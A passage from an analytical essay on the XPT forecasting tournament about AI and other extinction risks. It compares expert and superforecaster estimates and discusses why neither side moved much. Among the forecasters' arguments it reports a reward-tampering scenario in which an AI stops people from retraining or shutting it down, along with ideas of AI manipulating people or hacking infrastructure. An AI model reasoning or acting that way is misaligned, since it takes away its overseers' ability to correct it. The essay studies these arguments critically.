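The teams suggested many weapons an AI might use. Team 336 mentioned a pathogen that an AI might release on purpose or by accident. Team 341 raised Eric Drexler's idea of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, but noted that Drexler had since retreated from it. The same team told a story about a military computer virus that learns to improve itself, passes a test in which it starts a nuclear war, and then decides to start a real one on 1 May, under cover of the parades. Team 337 thought an AI could do major harm just by controlling supply chains, given the disruption that COVID-19 had caused.

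Team 343 gave specific objections to several of these ideas. It argued that an AI would need new knowledge as well as intelligence to make a new pathogen, and that gaining this knowledge would require many laboratory experiments. It doubted that any attacker, however clever, could design, build and spread a weapon able to kill 10% of humanity, especially without help from the intended victims. It had similar doubts about artificial proteins and nanomachines, which someone would have to manufacture and deploy on an enormous scale. Team 342 added that AI could also help defenders by making it easier to produce vaccines or shoot down drones, although the defences might take years to catch up.

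These objections received a direct but very general reply. When members of team 338 said it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone, colleagues replied that AGI could develop "technologies not currently contemplated". Because this reply names no particular weapon, no one can refute it by examining one, and a sceptic can't use it to work out how much higher his forecast should be. It will seem decisive to people who already believe that a superior intelligence would find a method, but empty to those who want to see the method.

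The argument over nuclear weapons was more specific. Team 344 saw no reason to give an AI any access to them. It wrote that nuclear war involves unavoidable delays, so faster decisions would bring no benefit, while a system that misread its sensors would add a great deal of danger. Members of team 338 thought that military planners were already looking for faster ways to respond to a suspected attack, and might hand part of the decision to AI in the mistaken belief that it would make fewer errors. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because team 344 was describing what a sensible government would do and team 338 what a real one might do. Evidence about military purchasing could have helped to decide between them.

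Forecasters with low estimates also expected people to fight back. Team 336 pointed out that an AI planning to kill everyone would first need control of mines, chip factories and robot manufacturing. During that period, the United States, Russia, China and other military powers would have time to notice and try to stop it. The usual answer was that there might be no such period. Some members of the same team argued that if AI systems can redesign themselves, they could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. The disagreement about defence therefore depended on how fast AI would progress, which the teams had not settled.

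### Whether remote populations would survive

The most concrete argument for a low extinction forecast concerned remote populations. Team 344 noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted groups that don't depend on any wider civilisation. Team 343 argued that an AI at war with humanity would mainly have to defeat the people who could threaten it, and would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

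Team 342 went further and wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. A tribe would keep the species alive, but the tournament counted any population below 5,000 as extinction, so one small tribe would not have been enough. The Sahara is a much better example for the sceptics, because an AI could kill 99% of its inhabitants and still leave about 20,000.

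Some forecasters replied that an AI would not have to hunt anyone. Team 338 imagined a system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Team 343 described one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. In both cases, people in the Sahara would die along with everyone else, without the AI needing a motive to kill them or a way to find them.

The oxygen example directly answers Team 339's argument that AI "would have to be explicitly focused on causing human extinction", because it describes an extinction without that aim. But it replaces a logistical problem with an engineering one, since changing a planet's atmosphere is an immense project that people would presumably notice and resist. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, no one tries to estimate how likely this would be by 2100. The sceptics also questioned the AI's motive. Team 337 asked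 why an AI seeking resources would confine itself to Earth when space has far more material.

The exchange matters much less for the catastrophe forecast. A disaster that spared every remote village on Earth could still kill more than 10% of humanity, so someone convinced by the argument about isolated peoples would have good reason to lower the extinction forecast and leave the catastrophe forecast nearly unchanged. However, Team 341 applied the general point about logistics to both questions, reasoning that killing even a tenth of the world's population would be a very large undertaking.

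### Whether AI would be misaligned

Team 337 doubted that all AI systems would have "ill intent". If they did interfere in human affairs, it suggested, they would be more likely to control people than to destroy them, because people could be useful. An AI expert on team 341 made an argument that requires no ill intent at all. It runs as follows:

1. Developers train a system to obtain as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that they use to mark good performance.
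2. A sufficiently capable system may find it cheaper to tamper with the source of the reward than to earn it by doing its job.
3. If people noticed the tampering, they would probably reprogram the system or shut it down.
4. The system could foresee this, and the only way to protect its reward would be to prevent people from interfering.
5. Preventing humanity from interfering would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

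The team added that a system pursuing an ever larger reward would need more and more computing power to record it, and might eventually convert all available matter into computers.

The expert's argument is a good reply to the point about ill intent, because none of its five steps involves hostility. It depends heavily on the assumption that an advanced system would keep pursuing the reward itself after training, instead of the tasks developers gave the reward for. A critic could have challenged that assumption, or asked why developers would not catch the tampering while the system was still too weak to resist. The low forecasters on team 341 instead said people would recognise the dangers and would not give AI sole control of nuclear weapons. Their reply was about what people would allow an AI to do, but the expert's argument was about a system that acts against people's wishes.

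The teams answered each other more directly on safety research. Team 339 thought the field's growing popularity made breakthroughs more likely, and warned that forecasters tend to underestimate defences when they have no base rate. Team 344 replied in effect that growth is not enough if the danger grows faster. It again cited the Hypermind contest, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only one with some connection to safety. The team called this an isolated data point, and one test is very little evidence for a difference between two fields of research.

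Team 336 also suggested that engineers might not get many chances to correct a mistake with a very powerful system. Optimists on team 337 expected fail-safes, AI systems limited to narrow functions, and other AIs that would keep dangerous ones in check. Team 342 described how this last safeguard could fail if rival AI systems fought for control of the future and wiped out humanity as a by-product. Forecasters therefore disagreed about whether having many AI systems would protect humanity or threaten it. That depends on whether the systems that restrain the dangerous ones are themselves safe.

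### Whether people would hand AI power

Many low forecasts rested on the belief that people would keep control of anything dangerous. A member of team 338 wrote that "a human will always be kept in the loop", meaning that a person would have to approve important decisions. Team 339 instead expected people to gradually hand over responsibility because it was efficient and convenient, until AI ran systems that people need to survive. This could happen without anyone making a reckless decision, so the prediction that nobody would knowingly give an AI dangerous powers does not rule it out.

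Forecasters on team 341 also replied that an AI might not need permission. A system much more capable than people could manipulate them into giving it access to important infrastructure, or break into the software that controls that infrastructure. This answers the objection about the human in the loop, but it again assumes an AI with abilities that the sceptics did not expect to see in time.

Forecasters gave the fewest arguments for their views on regulation. Team 337 recorded that its optimists thought governments would regulate AI if it became a risk, and that its pessimists "did not seem to think that regulation was possible". Hadshar quotes no reasons from that team for either view. A member of team 341 was more specific, suggesting that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws to discourage the riskiest research. An opponent could have asked whether the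 researchers would move abroad, or whether a government would give up a military advantage for safety. The control of nuclear and biological weapons offers useful precedents for these questions, and the tournament included experts in both fields.

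## How far apart the groups were and how little they moved

In July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's final forecasts in a working paper. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that even these lower figures are large for events so extreme. He says the experts' forecasts are roughly in line with earlier published estimates and the superforecasters' are at the low end of them. He warns that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, so both groups' numbers could be too high or too low.

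The gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement looked at the 95% confidence intervals around the medians for total extinction risk. The upper limit was about twice the lower limit for superforecasters, three times for most of the experts, and five times for those who study existential risk in general. These intervals measure how precisely a sample of this size locates a group's median. They don't account for each forecaster's own uncertainty or for any bias in who volunteered.

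### The gap on AI

The experts' AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists. The percentages below are the final medians Hadshar reports, and the last two columns compare them.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 6.8 |
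| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |

The gap between the groups grows with the time horizon in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio. This pattern would appear if the groups expected a similar danger to arrive at different times, since they would then disagree most, in relative terms, about the early dates. However, the 200-fold ratio for extinction by 2030 deserves little weight, because the superforecasters' median is one in a million and few people have practice telling such a probability from one in 100,000.

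The medians also suggest that the groups differed modestly about whether an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, and much more about whether there would be a catastrophe at all. Nearly any extinction caused by AI would also count as a catastrophe, so dividing a group's extinction median by its catastrophe median estimates the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill almost everyone. For 2100, this gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. These figures are approximate, because a ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio a typical individual had in mind. The teams' long argument about whether an AI could reach people in the Sahara and Papua New Guinea mostly concerned the smaller disagreement, about extinction.

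Estimates varied within both groups. In the first stage, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 anywhere from zero to 21.9%, so at least one of them was far more worried than the typical AI expert.

### Nuclear war as a comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by nuclear war before 2100 was 0.074%, and the nuclear experts' was 0.55%. The difference is about half a percentage point, compared with 2.6 points for AI.

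In relative terms, the specialists and superforecasters disagreed almost as much about nuclear extinction as about AI extinction. The nuclear experts' median was 7.4 times the superforecasters', and for AI extinction the ratio was 7.9. Only about ten nuclear specialists took part, so the close match may be a coincidence. But it gives some reason to doubt that the disagreement was peculiar to AI. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and are known to work, yet the nuclear specialists also thought extinction was much more likely than the superforecasters did.

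The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (2.13%), but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Apparently they believed that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people but would very rarely kill everyone. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a much larger gap between AI (10%) and nuclear war (0.1%), but his figures are for the loss of humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which is a broader outcome than extinction.

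Participants who gave higher numbers for AI also tended to give higher numbers for nuclear weapons and biological threats. If the dispute had been only about what machines will be able to do, people who feared AI would have had no particular reason to be more afraid of a natural pandemic. Karger suggests in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the common factor may be a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. The pattern may instead reflect differences in how people use numbers. Someone who seldom enters anything below 1% will look more worried about every risk than someone who is comfortable writing 0.001%.

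### Who moved, and in which direction

Four months of discussion changed these forecasts very little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds even among the most active participants, who had the best chance of earning money by persuading others.

The small changes in the AI forecasts varied by group. During the persuasion stages, the superforecasters generally became more sceptical, which moved them away from the experts. The AI specialists also lowered their forecasts, by enough to narrow the gap between them and the superforecasters somewhat. The experts on existential risk in general showed no clear pattern, neither moving towards the middle nor becoming consistently more worried.

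The superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were lower at the end of the tournament than at the start, even though they had spent weeks in teams with people who could make the case for worrying about AI. This makes it harder to argue that they simply had not heard that case. It doesn't prove that the experts' arguments backfired, because the superforecasters had first spent a whole stage talking among themselves and may have lowered one another's estimates before they met an expert.

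A median can also stay stable despite a good deal of persuasion. One expert recalled convincing quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by pointing out things they had not considered and partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. If a superforecaster raises her estimate of AI extinction from 5% to 10%, the group's median stays at 0.38%, because both estimates are above it. A median changes only when people near the middle move or when someone crosses it. Movements in opposite directions can also cancel out.

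### Percentage points and odds

Whether the groups converged at all depends partly on how one measures the distance. The simplest measure subtracts one probability from the other. Another compares odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p)

On AI catastrophe by 2100, the experts ended at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%, a gap of 9.87 percentage points. The experts' odds (0.136) were 6.3 times the superforecasters' (0.0218).

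The two measures differ because, under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that reflects how strongly it favours one answer over the other. Suppose that after the tournament both groups had learned of a new safety technique and agreed that it should halve the odds of an AI catastrophe. The experts would have gone from 12% to 6.4% and the superforecasters from 2.13% to 1.08%. The gap would have shrunk from 9.87 to 5.3 percentage points, but the experts' odds would still have been 6.3 times the superforecasters', because both groups would have responded to the news in the same way. The smaller gap would not mean that either group had come closer to the other's reasons.

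The gap between the groups can shrink in percentage points while growing as a ratio of odds. If experts fell from 15% to 12% and superforecasters fell from 3% to 2%, the gap would narrow from 12 points to 10, but the ratio of the odds would rise from 5.7 to 6.7. This invented case resembles what happened on AI, where both groups became less worried and the experts had started with higher estimates. A modest narrowing in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that the two sides persuaded each other.

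Percentage points matter more to a government deciding how much to spend, because the expected number of deaths depends on the probability itself. Odds are better for judging whether two people have come to interpret the evidence similarly, but they give great weight to differences between tiny probabilities, such as one in a million and one in 5,000, which forecasters may not have thought about carefully. A survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament found that people's answers can change enormously depending on the format in which they give them.

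### The cost of the largest training run

The AI specialists changed their forecasts of AI risk far less than their forecast of how much the computing power for the most expensive AI experiment would cost. During the tournament, they cut their median forecast of that cost from $10 billion to $180 million, a factor of more than 50.

Participants discussing a question about cost can look up the price of computing power, estimate what past systems cost to train, and ask how many companies could afford to spend a hundred times more. A participant who has overlooked one of these facts can learn it from a single comment. Participants have no comparable facts to look up when they estimate the chance that a machine will deceive its makers in 2070.

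The change may have been so large partly because few specialists answered the question, though. The detailed questions on computing were optional for most participants. A companion question, about the computing power used in the largest experiment, was answered by 33 superforecasters but only two AI specialists and five other experts. If as few specialists answered the cost question, one or two people correcting a hasty first answer could have moved the median by billions of dollars.

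The groups could also agree and still be wrong. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, one of FRI's follow-up articles, notes that the tournament's forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong when the article appeared. The superforecasters had expected $35 million and the experts $65 million.

### Agreement about the near future

The gap of less than a factor of two on training costs in 2024 was typical of questions about the next few years. FRI's working paper compared the participants most and least worried about AI and found surprisingly close agreement between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. The most worried participants predicted that the largest AI experiment in 2030 would cost $156 million, and the least worried predicted $100 million. Karger and colleagues likewise found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts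 about the distant future but not the near future.

This makes it harder to blame the dispute on different expectations about the next few years. If the worried participants had expected very rapid growth in spending and capabilities by 2030, their forecasts on these questions should have stood out. They may have thought the questions missed the developments that mattered, such as whether AI systems were starting to resist correction. FRI chose the 45 indicators without first finding out which results would change people's minds about extinction. But on these indicators, the worried and unworried participants expected similar things and still drew very different conclusions about what would follow.

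*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares both groups' forecasts with the default assumptions of a model by Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The superforecasters and the experts both differed substantially from Epoch's assumptions about investment and progress in algorithms.

The two groups were closer still on where resources should go. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, assign 100 new researchers, and spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, except that after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second for the $50 billion.

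The exception may reflect how the superforecasters were thinking. The $10,000 and the 100 researchers would be added to what the world already spends, while the $50 billion would be the whole budget. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger, but that governments and charities neglect AI by comparison, would answer this way. Even a low-probability risk can be important, since a 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. The two groups could therefore differ eightfold on the probability of extinction and still agree about where the next grant should go, though they would presumably disagree about more drastic measures, such as halting AI development.

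### Whether AI timelines explain the gap

If the superforecasters gave low estimates mainly because they doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon, the gap should close once everyone assumes that it does. In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. It also asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as world output in some year exceeding the highest earlier annual total by more than 15%.

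The table below uses medians from Hadshar. The first row shows the tournament forecasts of the people who answered the survey. These respondents were slightly less worried about AI than the participants as a whole.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
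| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

If they assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples and the experts' triples. The experts' estimate falls from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so most of the relative gap remains. The gap in percentage points grows from 1.8 to 5.

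The same figures limit how likely each group can have thought AGI was. A person's overall estimate of extinction from AI must be at least as large as the part that comes from worlds where AGI arrives by 2070:

P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction, given AGI by 2070)

Someone who held both of the superforecasters' medians could therefore give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 0.225 / 1, or 22.5%. For the experts' medians, the limit is 2 / 6, or about 33%. If both were at their limits, the difference over timing would account for a factor of about 1.5 in the ninefold gap, and the difference over what happens after AGI arrives for the remaining factor of six.

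The estimates depended heavily on how the survey defined the technology. When it asked about transformative AI, the experts' estimate for 2100 rose only to 3%, and the gap shrank to a factor of three. Perhaps they thought that a world whose economy was growing by more than 15% a year would have kept its AI systems under reasonable control. Only 23 experts answered, so a few different answers could also have changed the median noticeably.

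Given AGI by 2070, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 raises the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from 1% to 3%, but the experts' only from 6% to 7%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the superforecasters expected about two-thirds of the risk before 2200 to come after 2100, while the experts expected only about a seventh to come then. Their disagreement about timing was therefore largely about how long people would survive alongside AGI, and less about when AGI would arrive.

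All these comparisons are less secure because the tournament and the survey worded their questions differently. The tournament had asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction. The survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked participants to assume AGI and then give "the probability of human extinction", without naming a cause. Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of the risk from AI, and many participants probably did too. But the conditional medians of 1% and 6% are identical to the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause in the main tournament. If some participants included nuclear war and pandemics, part of the apparent effect of assuming AGI comes from the change of question, though the sixfold gap between the groups remains either way.

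The superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive late, and their hardware forecasts do not fully explain why. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* entered some of the tournament's forecasts into researcher Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The model gave earlier dates than the superforecasters did when FRI asked them about timelines directly. Either they expected obstacles that the model leaves out, or they had not worked through what their computing forecasts implied.

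The share of catastrophic risk that experts attribute to AI also depends on how fast they assume AI will progress. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that the median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI if capabilities advance rapidly, and roughly 30% if they advance slowly. This difference among experts is large, but it concerns AI's share of the total risk and does not explain why experts and superforecasters would disagree about the same scenario.

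### Predicting other people's forecasts

Participants were paid for predicting each other's views, and in both groups those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, from AI and from other causes. At first sight, this favours the lower estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, and the median for AI catastrophe was 3%, compared with 12%. The top fifth of superforecasters gave medians of 0.088% and 1.82%, also below those of their group.

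If the people who are best at predicting others are also best at predicting the future, this is a reason to believe the sceptics. The top scorers in each group were also relatively close, with the experts' estimate of extinction less than three times the superforecasters', though the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar notes evidence that skill at predicting others goes with accuracy on short-range questions, but adds that nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts about 2100. Short-range accuracy itself does not favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between accuracy on the questions that had resolved and beliefs about existential risk.

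The superforecasters were better overall than the experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known their colleagues' habits without understanding the future any better.

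This explanation is plausible but incomplete. By the same logic, the experts should have been better at predicting experts, and they were not. The experts came from several fields, so belonging to the group may have taught them less about its other members. The superforecasters may also have been better at understanding people who disagreed with them, which would have made up for their lack of inside knowledge. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk tended to overestimate how worried others were, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

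### The starting gap and its persistence

The two groups began far apart on AI, and four months of paid argument failed to bring them together. These two facts may need separate explanations. For instance, the organisers may have recruited AI specialists who were already unusually worried. This would raise the experts' first forecasts, but it would not explain why they stayed worried, since worried people can still change their minds when they hear a good objection.

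Low effort could explain why the forecasts moved so little, since participants who barely read each other's arguments would have had no reason to revise their own estimates. But it can't explain the gap that existed before the discussion began. It also doesn't easily explain why the superforecasters became more sceptical during the debate, because people who ignore a discussion should keep their original estimates.

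## Whether selection or low effort explains the result

The Forecasting Research Institute's 80 experts were 32 specialists in AI, 15 in long-run risks to humanity in general, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change. Some were well-published researchers at leading AI laboratories, and others were graduate students. According to the institute, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In the institute's survey, 44% of the experts said they had worked directly on causes related to existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

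### Whether the experts were unusually worried

People who already fear AI are more likely to go to such meetups, choose a career in the field and accept an invitation to a four-month tournament about extinction. People who go for other reasons may pick up the fear from their friends. Either way, FRI's AI specialists would have started out more worried than AI researchers in general.

The effect on the median could be large when forecasts differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Suppose 42% of 30 AI specialists, about 13 people, had been to a meetup, and all 13 gave forecasts in the upper half of the group. The median of all 30 lies midway between the 15th and 16th lowest forecasts. Without the 13, it would be the 9th lowest forecast. This is the most that leaving those people out could lower the median.

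Attending a meetup doesn't show that someone is biased, since a person who had studied the risk carefully and found it high might well attend one too. The experts' numbers also differ from those of the movement's best-known author, Toby Ord. The nuclear specialists' figure for extinction was more than five times his figure for a broader outcome, and the AI specialists' figure was less than a third of his. People simply repeating *The Precipice* would not have produced these forecasts.

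Karger accepts much of the criticism. He told Rodriguez and Harris that some of the experts had ties to effective altruism and were perhaps younger than people usually expect experts to be. But he thinks selection could also have worked in the opposite direction, because the most worried specialists may have preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. He is reassured that the experts' forecasts resemble those in earlier surveys, but those surveys also depended on volunteers. Only 17% of the researchers invited to one large AI survey in 2022 replied, so the results may be similar just because similar people tend to answer.

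Selection among the superforecasters probably narrowed the gap. The three who declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong would presumably have given very low probabilities. If other superforecasters stayed away for the same reason, the 89 who joined were more worried than superforecasters in general.

### Doubts about both groups' credentials

Some participants were unimpressed by the experts. One superforecaster did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he met. A participant sceptical of AI risk complained that most of the people worried about it understood the technology only superficially and had not addressed serious criticisms of their views.

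These are personal impressions, and each participant saw only a small part of the tournament. At about a dozen people per team, the 169 participants would have filled 14 teams, each with two or three AI specialists. Half of the experts later dropped out. A participant could easily have spent the summer without meeting any of the tournament's well-published researchers.

Others questioned how the superforecasters were selected. One participant believed FRI had counted him as a superforecaster although he was not one, and another thought the selection had not been very strict. But the first was guessing how FRI had classified him, and FRI recruited from people the Good Judgment Project had already identified. A few misclassified people would also have had little effect on a median of 88 forecasts.

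If many of the AI specialists were weak, the superforecasters had good reason not to defer to them. That would help explain why the superforecasters did not raise their estimates, but it would not explain why the specialists kept theirs so much higher when the superforecasters had better forecasting records.

### Personality

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the two groups may have differed in temperament. Agreeing to debate extinction with strangers for months is a much more unusual choice for a busy scientist than for a superforecaster, who already sees forecasting tournaments as a normal way to spend free time. The scientists who agree may therefore score unusually high on openness, one of the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, and open people may be readier to accept unusual arguments about extinction.

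The reader proposed two tests. FRI could give everyone a personality questionnaire, and it could recruit a third group with equally little spare time, such as academics who work on unrelated subjects. The reader also expected the worried participants to score higher on neuroticism, which is associated with seeing the world as dangerous. Such a difference might explain why people who disagreed about extinction made similar forecasts about the next few years, and why those who feared AI also tended to fear pandemics and nuclear war.

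Without such tests, the idea remains a guess. It also has an awkward implication. People open to strange ideas should be fairly easy to persuade, so if openness brought the experts into the tournament, it should also have helped them take the superforecasters' objections seriously.

### Why selection does not explain the lack of movement

Selection can explain why the gap lasted only if FRI also happened to choose people who rarely change their minds.

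This explanation is plausible for the experts. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said that most of them had considered views on the topics before the tournament. Some had built careers on the danger and would have had a lot to lose by concluding that it was small. The explanation is much less plausible for the superforecasters, because the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments had revised their forecasts often and in small steps.

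The changes in the groups' forecasts also fit this explanation badly. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the AI specialists' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% in the first stage and 3% at the end. The superforecasters' median went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The specialists, who had more reason to be stubborn, halved their estimate, while the superforecasters, who are known for revising their forecasts, moved slightly away from the specialists' position.

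Karger doesn't put much weight on the experts' change. It is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't, since the participants had spent months talking to one another. He adds that news about AI safety during those months, rather than the superforecasters, might have made the experts less worried.

### Who dropped out

The alternative explanation is that participants did not work hard enough for the arguments to have an effect. Dropout is the best evidence for this. The same reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 2025 journal paper reports that only 111 people completed all four stages, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. These figures are quoted from *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison of the paper's two versions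 by the AI model Claude.

Karger calls the uneven dropout a big problem for measuring changes of mind. He is less worried about the final medians, because people who stayed changed little and he thinks those who left would have done the same. His view of those who left is hard to check, since nobody knows how the missing experts would have responded to three more months of argument.

Dropout may also make the groups look more stubborn than they were. The final median for AI extinction includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters, but only 72 completed every stage, so at least 16 of the forecasts came from people who did not. Someone who left in July could not be persuaded in September, but their old forecast still counted. This can't have mattered much for the superforecasters, because the 72 who finished could easily have moved the median if the experts had convinced them. It could have mattered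 more for the experts, half of whom left.

Dropout is a poor explanation of the overall pattern because it was heaviest among the experts, whose median fell by half, and lightest among the superforecasters, who barely moved. But the experts' departure may have affected the superforecasters by leaving them fewer people to argue against. If the finishers were evenly mixed, a team of 12 had about eight superforecasters and four experts, only one or two of whom specialised in AI. When the AI specialists were busy, nobody on the team may have been able to answer a technical objection.

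### Participants' accounts of the debate

Several participants later described the tournament online. Those who wrote may have been unusually disappointed or unusually keen, and they were recalling events from months before, so their accounts are only testimony about particular teams. The writers agree on several practical problems.

The first obstacle was time. One participant found a note showing that an early forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. At that pace, first answers to 15 questions would take over 22 hours, about half the minimum time the organisers had asked for over the whole tournament. The participant remembered usually waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the details of the question. Teammates' notes were often hasty and hard to follow. The participant felt no connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and thought teams of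 three to five would have worked better.

Laird, another participant, doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. He had often changed his mind in conversation, but could not remember ever doing so in a thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind each disagreement. One superforecaster said the website added to the difficulty because he had to click through many pages to find new comments. He also recalled that forecasts often stayed hidden from teammates because the forecaster had entered something in the wrong order.

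With 59 questions in the tournament, participants could give little attention to each one. McCluskey would have preferred to ignore most of them and concentrate on a few that divided the teams, such as when AI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong and how suddenly it would pass human ability. An expert in biology also wanted fewer questions. The sceptic who had found the worried camp superficial thought the format worked well enough when people disagreed only in degree, but failed on AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals.

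Participants differed on when the debate was most useful. McCluskey thought his team had got most of the benefit after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Another participant had the best discussions in the later stages. A third recalled that by then people had been working for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post comments, as they had in the first team stage. Many superforecasters and experts were therefore already tired when the two groups met. The third participant later added that declining effort contributed to the result, but that biases on both sides mattered more. He wondered whether the months in separate teams had made people loyal to their group and therefore stubborn.

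Some answers were plainly careless. One participant saw teammates give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Someone else estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever be born in the future. A member of another team said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that one man ruled out human extinction unless God decided on it. A few absurd numbers usually don't change a median much, but team members can't do much to persuade each other when two-thirds of them are silent.

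At least one of the people who withdrew was a sceptic, not a worried expert with better things to do. He had put a lot of thought into his first forecasts but lost interest when nobody on his team, himself included, started a discussion. He also found it tedious to reword the same general doubt about extinction for question after question, and felt that the questions pushed him to take the danger seriously.

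Others reported serious attempts to persuade their teammates, some of them successful. One expert recalled convincing quite a few people to raise their estimates. A biology expert gave biological catastrophes a higher probability than the superforecasters did because of advances in synthetic biology, but he could not persuade them, partly because the rules on dangerous information limited what he could say. McCluskey, himself a superforecaster, said many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

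Karger, who followed the discussions as an administrator, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were of very high quality, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He could not say what share were of each kind. He defends the tournament by arguing that critics can always say participants should have spent more time, and that the XPT got more work from experts and superforecasters than any other study of these risks. This is a fair point about the XPT's value as a survey, but it does less to explain why people were not persuaded, since the tournament could have been more thorough than every earlier study and still not thorough enough.

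### Whether the most active participants moved more

The Forecasting Research Institute found few changes of mind even among the most active participants. This is the best available evidence against low effort as the explanation, because if low effort had kept people from changing their minds, those who worked hardest should have changed the most.

The comparison is limited, though, because FRI did not assign activity levels at random. People with the firmest opinions may have posted the most, in which case their stubbornness could hide a real benefit from taking part. Website activity also measures how much someone writes better than how carefully they read. A participant who posted 50 comments defending her own forecast would look very engaged, even if she never tried to understand the other side.

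Hard work by one person may not be enough to change his mind, either. An active superforecaster who asked a good question about machine learning and waited ten days for a vague answer would have had little reason to revise his estimate. Comparing active and inactive members of the same slow, crowded tournament cannot show how the active ones would have behaved with better partners, fewer questions and live conversation. Testing that requires a different format, which the Forecasting Research Institute tried in April and May 2023. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this smaller, more intensive study, in which the two sides again stayed far apart.

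### Pressure from the majority

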